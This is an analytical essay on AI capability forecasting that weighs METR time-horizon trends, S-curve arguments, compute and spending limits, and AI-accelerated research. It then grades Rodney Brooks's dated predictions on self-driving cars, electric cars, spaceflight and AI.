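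Cotra's forecast failed in the other direction. On 14 January 2026 she predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, slightly above the long-run trend, with an 80% chance that it would be under 40 hours. By early March she no longer found 24 hours very plausible and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours. Like Brooks's 2004 forecast for genome sequencing, she had extrapolated an exponential that was too slow.

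Forecasters have also overestimated progress. Before GPT-5 came out, Greenblatt found the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling, and thought such progress might lead to an eight-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a time horizon of a little over two hours.

On balance, these forecasts are evidence against assuming that AI progress is about to slow down. They are weaker evidence that extrapolation works, because all three concern the same measure over little more than a year. Farmer and Lafond found that fast years tend to come in runs, so three forecasts from one fast stretch aren't independent tests.

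### The case for an S-curve

In February 2026, Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data fit an S-curve whose steepest point had already passed. They presented this mainly to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, and less as a forecast of their own.

So far their curve has predicted new results poorly. Past its steepest point, each new model should add less than the one before. Opus 4.5 added about two and a half hours to GPT-5's horizon in under four months, and Opus 4.6, which came out the same month as their paper, added about seven more in less than three. The confidence interval on that last result is too wide for it to settle the matter alone, but METR was still reporting exponential improvement on checkable tasks in November. Epoch's index of general capability, which combines many benchmarks, doesn't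 show a slowdown either. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on it in November, above the previous trend for reasoning models.

A benchmark score can't go above 100%, so it has to level off even if the models keep improving. Forecasters can easily mistake that leveling off for an S-curve in the models' abilities.

A better argument for a slowdown starts with the causes of recent progress. METR's trend sped up while growth in chip supply was slowing, so something besides the number of chips must have contributed. Much of the contribution probably came from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and coding. Epoch also finds that progress sped up after late 2024, when labs began releasing models that reason at length before answering. This change looks much like one of Brooks's isolated events, and reinforcement learning could plausibly be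 the "other sort of engine" he said GPTs would need.

It may also be hard to repeat. Suppose a lab raises the share of its training compute spent on reinforcement learning from 1% to 50%. Its compute for reinforcement learning grows fiftyfold, on top of any growth in its total compute. After that, compute for reinforcement learning can't grow much faster than the total.

Money is another limit. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion. If that rate kept quadrupling each year, it would reach $640 billion in two years and about $2.6 trillion in three, around a twelfth of US GDP. Electricity is a slower constraint, but the power needed for training is doubling every year, according to the AI Index, and ten more doublings would multiply it by a thousand. Spending will almost certainly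 stop growing at this rate before 2030. Better algorithms could still keep capability growing for a while, so the limit on spending doesn't show when the trend will end.

### Two bets about what happens next

AI itself might supply the better algorithms. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and AI probably accounted for most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

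Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into steps. Better models do more research work, the extra work produces more progress, and the progress produces better models. The loop could stall at the second step if researchers, human or AI, have plenty of ideas but not enough computing power to test them. Davidson thinks that a twofold speed-up rules out the strongest versions of this worry, but that a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later.

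According to Transformer, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has called METR's time-horizon benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI. In the scenario, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and superintelligence follows within months. Mowshowitz reads METR's findings at Anthropic as several months ahead of that timeline, and writes that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. Brooks considers this kind of takeoff the worst case of exponentialism, and the next two years will test these forecasts.

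Brooks (2026) gives his latest view in *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does*, published on 8 November. He grants that neural networks and reinforcement learning are having "tremendous success after success". That is hard to reconcile with an isolated event, unless the event is still going on. He now argues that these methods may stop producing advances, as steam power did, and that nobody knows when. He wants researchers to start working on the successors now, because new technologies take decades to become practical.

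The advice is sensible, but Brooks attaches no date to his warning, so nothing that happens by 2028 could refute it. Steam is also an awkward example for someone who expects AI to disappoint soon. Brooks himself says that engineers first used it at scale in 1712 and that it kept transforming the world for about two hundred years.

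## How have Brooks's own predictions turned out?

On 1 January 2018, less than four months after he published the seven errors, Brooks published *My Dated Predictions*, which put dates on 43 possible developments in self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight. He promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050, when he will be 95. He introduced them by complaining that people underestimate how long a technology takes to spread once it has been shown to work, which is one of his seven errors, "speed of deployment". The predictions therefore test that idea better than they test his argument about exponentials, although a few bear on both.

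### Labels and colours

Brooks uses three labels. NET 2028 ("no earlier than") means the event won't happen before 2028, BY 2028 means it will happen by the end of that year, and NIML ("not in my lifetime") means not before 2050. Some events have both a NET and a BY date, which give a window.

Brooks explains his colours in *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*. Green means he was right. Red means he was too pessimistic, because the event came sooner than he said it could, and blue means he was too optimistic, for example because a BY year passed and nothing happened. A NET prediction turns red if the event comes early, but a late event doesn't make it wrong. Brooks reserved a paler blue for NET predictions that had come true but looked naive as the years went by. He used it in 2022 for his prediction about driverless-only freeway lanes, which nobody was building.

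Brooks (2025) added another verdict, "hemming and hawing", for events that seem to have happened but not in the way companies had promised. His main example is Waymo, Google's driverless taxi company. He had predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with a free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By January 2025 he admitted that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", about eight years early. He doesn't count it as a miss, because Waymo's staff remotely instruct cars that get stuck.

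Waymo's remote staff do matter. During a San Francisco power cut in December 2025, the cars sent so many requests for help at dark traffic lights that the staff couldn't keep up, and stationary Waymos blocked intersections. But the passengers ride without a driver, and another grader might well have called this prediction wrong, which would make it the worst miss in the tables.

### The tables in 2026

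In July 2026 Brooks retired his long tables of predictions with *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. He marked seven predictions before their dates arrived, which left 19 open, including five labeled NIML ("not in my lifetime"). Some of the best-known predictions now stand as follows.

| Prediction | Label | Situation | Brooks's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | Waymo served 5 cities in 2025 and planned 10 for 2026 | Right |
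| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | NET 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 | Right |
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | LLMs took off in 2023 | Right |
| Popular press reports that the era of deep learning is over | BY 2020 | Some articles on AI's limits | Right |
| Suborbital tourist flights more than once a week | BY 2026 | 7 flights in 2025, then a pause | Too optimistic |
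| A major city reserves a district for driverless cars | BY 2031 | No known plans | "In grave danger" |
| A conversational agent with long-term context | Deployed by 2025 | Chatbots with limited memory | Too optimistic |

Brooks's taxi prediction is safe, because Waymo would have to expand from ten cities to fifty during 2027 for it to fail. He has agreed to count services with remote helpers, which makes the prediction easier to disprove. If he had also applied that looser definition to his 2032 prediction, he would have had to mark it wrong.

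The space tourism prediction failed because Blue Origin changed its plans. Only two companies sell suborbital flights, and the other, Virgin Galactic, hasn't flown since June 2024. Blue Origin had said it was working towards weekly flights. Then NASA reopened the competition to land its astronauts on the Moon, and in January 2026 Blue Origin paused its tourist flights for two years to concentrate on that. Brooks introduces this prediction as one that proved correct, but concedes a few paragraphs later that he was too optimistic.

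His prediction of the "next big thing" is harder to grade. In 2018 he wrote that people were already working on it and had published papers about it. That fits LLMs well, since the paper that introduced their basic design, the transformer, came out in June 2017. Brooks says he had no idea it would be LLMs and was "lucky on that date". But the prediction was for something *beyond* deep learning, and LLMs are deep learning. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* he considered candidates including transformers and complained that they all seemed to be derivatives of deep learning. If that was all he got, he wrote, he would "probably have to give myself a bad grade", but he later gave himself a good one for LLMs.

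Brooks also scored himself generously on his prediction that the press would declare deep learning over. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* he marked it as met, mostly because of an article in *The Economist* with the headline "An understanding of AI's limitations is starting to sink in". An article about AI's limitations doesn't declare deep learning over. Such a declaration would have been wrong anyway, so the prediction could only show that Brooks could anticipate press coverage.

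Brooks may have judged his prediction about a conversational agent too harshly. The prediction was for a system that keeps long-term context and doesn't fall into obvious repeated patterns. In 2024 he agreed that ChatGPT avoided such patterns, and by 2025 it could save facts about a user and refer back to earlier conversations. In January 2026 he still judged that he had been too optimistic, because he thinks real long-term context needs something like a memory of events, and probably a model that keeps updating itself.

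### How much credit does he deserve?

If each date counts as a separate entry, the tables contain 53 entries, of which 36 are NETs ("no earlier than"), ten are BYs ("by" a given date) and six are NIMLs ("not in my lifetime"). The remaining entry, for the conversational agent, is just "2025". Because most entries are NETs, Brooks's record looks better than it would if he had to name the year each thing would happen. For example, "No city on Mars before 2019" would have been a safe but worthless prediction.

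The BYs are riskier, since delay can make them wrong. Eight of the ten are settled, and by his own marking he got six right and two wrong. The other miss was his prediction that a second US company would launch people into orbit by 2022, which Boeing did in June 2024. Three of the six successes are about academics or journalists discussing the limits of deep learning. One of these is labelled BY 2017, a year that was already over when he published the list.

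All six predictions that Brooks marked right early in July 2026 are NETs. The only BY he marked early was about space tourism.

Brooks grades his NET dates as lower bounds but sometimes talks about them as estimates. He says his NET 2030 prediction for a robot that can get around almost any US home is "in real danger" because nobody has demonstrated one in a laboratory, though under his own rules that makes the prediction safer. He now considers his dates for people on Mars, NET 2032 and NET 2036, "wildly optimistic", yet he expects to mark them "not wrong" when the time comes. Many of his dates were too early as estimates.

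He doesn't give probabilities either, so readers can't tell a bold NET from a near-certainty. If he had said he was 90% sure of certain predictions, readers could check whether about nine in ten of them came true. Brooks raised another problem himself in 2022, when he asked whether he deserved credit for predicting that dedicated freeway lanes and self-parking garages wouldn't arrive soon, since nobody had been working on them.

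Brooks was much closer to the truth about self-driving cars than the people building them. He keeps a chart of 20 forecasts about the cars that company executives had made by 2017. Eighteen of them should have come true by the end of 2025, and according to Brooks none has. In April 2019 Elon Musk promised a million Tesla robotaxis by the end of 2020. Brooks and the investor Kai-Fu Lee agreed to eat all of them, but Tesla had none by that date. Predicting that something won't happen before a certain date is informative when powerful people insist that it will happen sooner.

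### Electric cars and Falcon 9

Hardly any of these predictions involve a growth rate. Most are about when companies will sell or run something in the physical world, and none is about how well AI will write code, prove theorems or do research. Brooks could therefore get every one right even if AI capabilities grew exponentially for decades.

Brooks's prediction about electric cars is the best test of his argument about exponentials. When he made it, people on social media told him he was far too pessimistic. Electric cars had 1.7% of the US market in 2020, so reaching 30% by 2027 would take about four doublings in seven years. By the third quarter of 2022 their share was about 6%, well ahead of that pace, and sales had risen 68% in a year. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, Brooks calculated that growth of 68% a year would bring the share to 28% in 2025. He warned that "one quarter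 of big growth" doesn't make a trend, but he began to wonder whether he had been a year too pessimistic.

In 2025 the share was under 8.5%, less than a third of what that extrapolation gave. Growth had slowed to little more than 10% a year. Brooks blames the difficulty of charging a car without a private parking space, the cost of replacing tyres more often, and later the end of federal tax credits. He warns about this kind of slowdown, and the data from 2022 gave little sign of it. But the technology hadn't reached a limit. In Norway, which taxes petrol cars heavily, 89% of new cars sold in 2024 were fully electric. A forecaster had to predict American policy and habits as well as extend the growth curve.

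Brooks also says he certainly didn't foresee how fast launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket would grow. The rocket had launched 46 times in the eight years before his predictions, and he didn't predict how often it would fly. By 1 January 2026 the total had reached 582. Brooks describes this as a "sustained growth rate of 38% year over year".

His 38% is the annual growth of the running total of launches, not of the number of launches per year. The total rose from 46 to 582 in eight years, which is compound growth of 37% a year, or 38% with the 11 flights of the larger Falcon Heavy included. But a running total rises even when the launch rate stays the same. If SpaceX had launched exactly 67 rockets in each of the eight years, the total would also have gone from 46 to 582, with the same 37% annual growth.

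SpaceX's launch rate rose greatly, from an average of fewer than six a year in the first eight years to 67 a year in the next eight. By the end of the second period, it was launching more than three times a week. But totals for two periods aren't enough to tell whether the growth was exponential, which is the same problem Brooks had with iPods and quantum computers.

Falcon 9 spread quickly, which counts against Brooks's view that hardware spreads slowly. One reason is that SpaceX was its own customer for about half of the launches, including those for its Starlink internet satellites, so it didn't have to wait for other companies to want more rockets. SpaceX's next rocket, the much bigger Starship, may not spread as fast. In November 2024 SpaceX's president said she wouldn't be surprised by 400 Starship launches within four years. A year later Starship had still not put anything into orbit,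 and Brooks remarked that she was still 400 launches away.

### Claims about AI that he didn't date

Brooks's judgments about AI capability, most of which are outside the tables, have held up much worse than his predictions about cars. In the 2017 essay, for example, he wrote that programs couldn't yet read a page of code as well as a beginner and weren't close to doing AI research.

The first claim was fair in 2017 but was clearly no longer true by 2023, when LLMs could explain and correct a page of code far better than a beginner. They still made mistakes that a beginner wouldn't. The first time Brooks used ChatGPT, it gave him detailed instructions for calling Apple software functions that didn't exist, and responded with an apology when he asked for the documentation. By January 2026 he was praising the rapid progress of specialised coding assistants in what he called a "narrow use field".

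That field includes much of the daily work of AI research, which METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests AI is already speeding up. But speeding up human researchers falls short of the Singularity, which requires a machine that is better than people at AI research. So Brooks was right in 2017 that this was a long way off, if nine years is a long way. But he used the code-reading example to show how far off it was, and programs gained that ability in about six years.

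His later comments have the same weakness. In January 2020 he noted that AI companies were boasting about computing power that grew many times faster than Moore's law, and he called the results since 2012 "not very impressive" compared with what a 20-watt human brain learns in the same time. That month Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues published their scaling laws. A year later Brooks wrote that GPT-3's rambling would keep it out of "any serious product", and a reader asked him to at least address how such models improve with size. Less than two years later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, built on an improved version of GPT-3.

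In January 2024 Brooks warned that another AI winter, a collapse in funding and interest, might be "just around the corner". Hiltzik (2024) quoted the warning in *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?*, published in the *Los Angeles Times*. Nearly three years later, spending on AI is still climbing steeply. In January 2025 Brooks wrote that making LLMs bigger was probably no longer making them much better. He may have been partly right about size alone, since much of the progress that year came from reinforcement learning. But anyone who took this to mean that progress was about to slow would have been badly wrong.

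### Four speeds

In August 2026 Brooks defended his general outlook by arguing that research, hype, deployment and economic change move at four different speeds, and that people go wrong by jumping from one to another. Research is slow. Today's networks use artificial neurons that date from about 1960, but deep learning didn't overtake other image-recognition methods until 2012, and LLMs took another decade. Hype can change within a year. In mid-2025 Brooks saw no ads for AI agents on San Francisco's buses, and a year later nearly every AI ad on them was for agents. Deployment takes decades even for software. Programmers began developing the free operating system Linux in 1991, and Microsoft didn't adopt it until 2012. Changing a whole economy takes even longer.

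Radiology illustrates the gap between what a system can do and what happens to jobs. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously be better than radiologists within five years. Brooks pointed out in 2025 that radiologists were using deep learning and that the world needed more radiologists than ever.

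His account also allows for rapid progress in AI. He writes that once an idea works well in the laboratory, a "gold rush phase" often follows, with major improvements every six months or so. Forecasters who extrapolate AI capabilities could accept this and disagree with him only about how long the phase will last.

The four speeds are a weaker answer to people who expect AI to speed up AI research. Deployment is slow mainly because cautious businesses have to change how they work, and an AI company using its own agents doesn't have to persuade anyone else, much as SpaceX doesn't when it launches its own satellites. A feedback loop inside a few laboratories could run for years before hospitals or factories changed much.

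Brooks has made a new set of predictions for the ten years from 2026 to 2035, in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* (2025). One is about quantum computers. The other four concern AI and robots:

- **Self-driving cars:** Waymo and Amazon's Zoox will decide whether they succeed in the US. How often people have to intervene will determine whether they make money.
- **Humanoid robots:** Their dexterity in real use will stay "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. Walking humanoids will remain too dangerous to stand near unless someone invents new kinds of mechanism.
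- **Neural computation:** Researchers will try out networks that go well beyond today's artificial neurons. Several candidates will emerge by 2036, but no clear winner.
- **LLMs:** The useful ones will be able to explain which data led to an answer, and companies will compete over the machinery that keeps them under control.

The prediction about neural computation is probably the riskiest, because AI agents that speed up research could also speed up the search for a replacement. The one about robot hands will be easy to check in an extreme case, but "pathetic" is vague enough that Brooks could equivocate in others. He predicts what people will have to build around LLMs but sets no limit on what LLMs will be able to do, so even if all his predictions prove correct in 2036, that wouldn't settle whether LLMs' abilities had kept growing exponentially.
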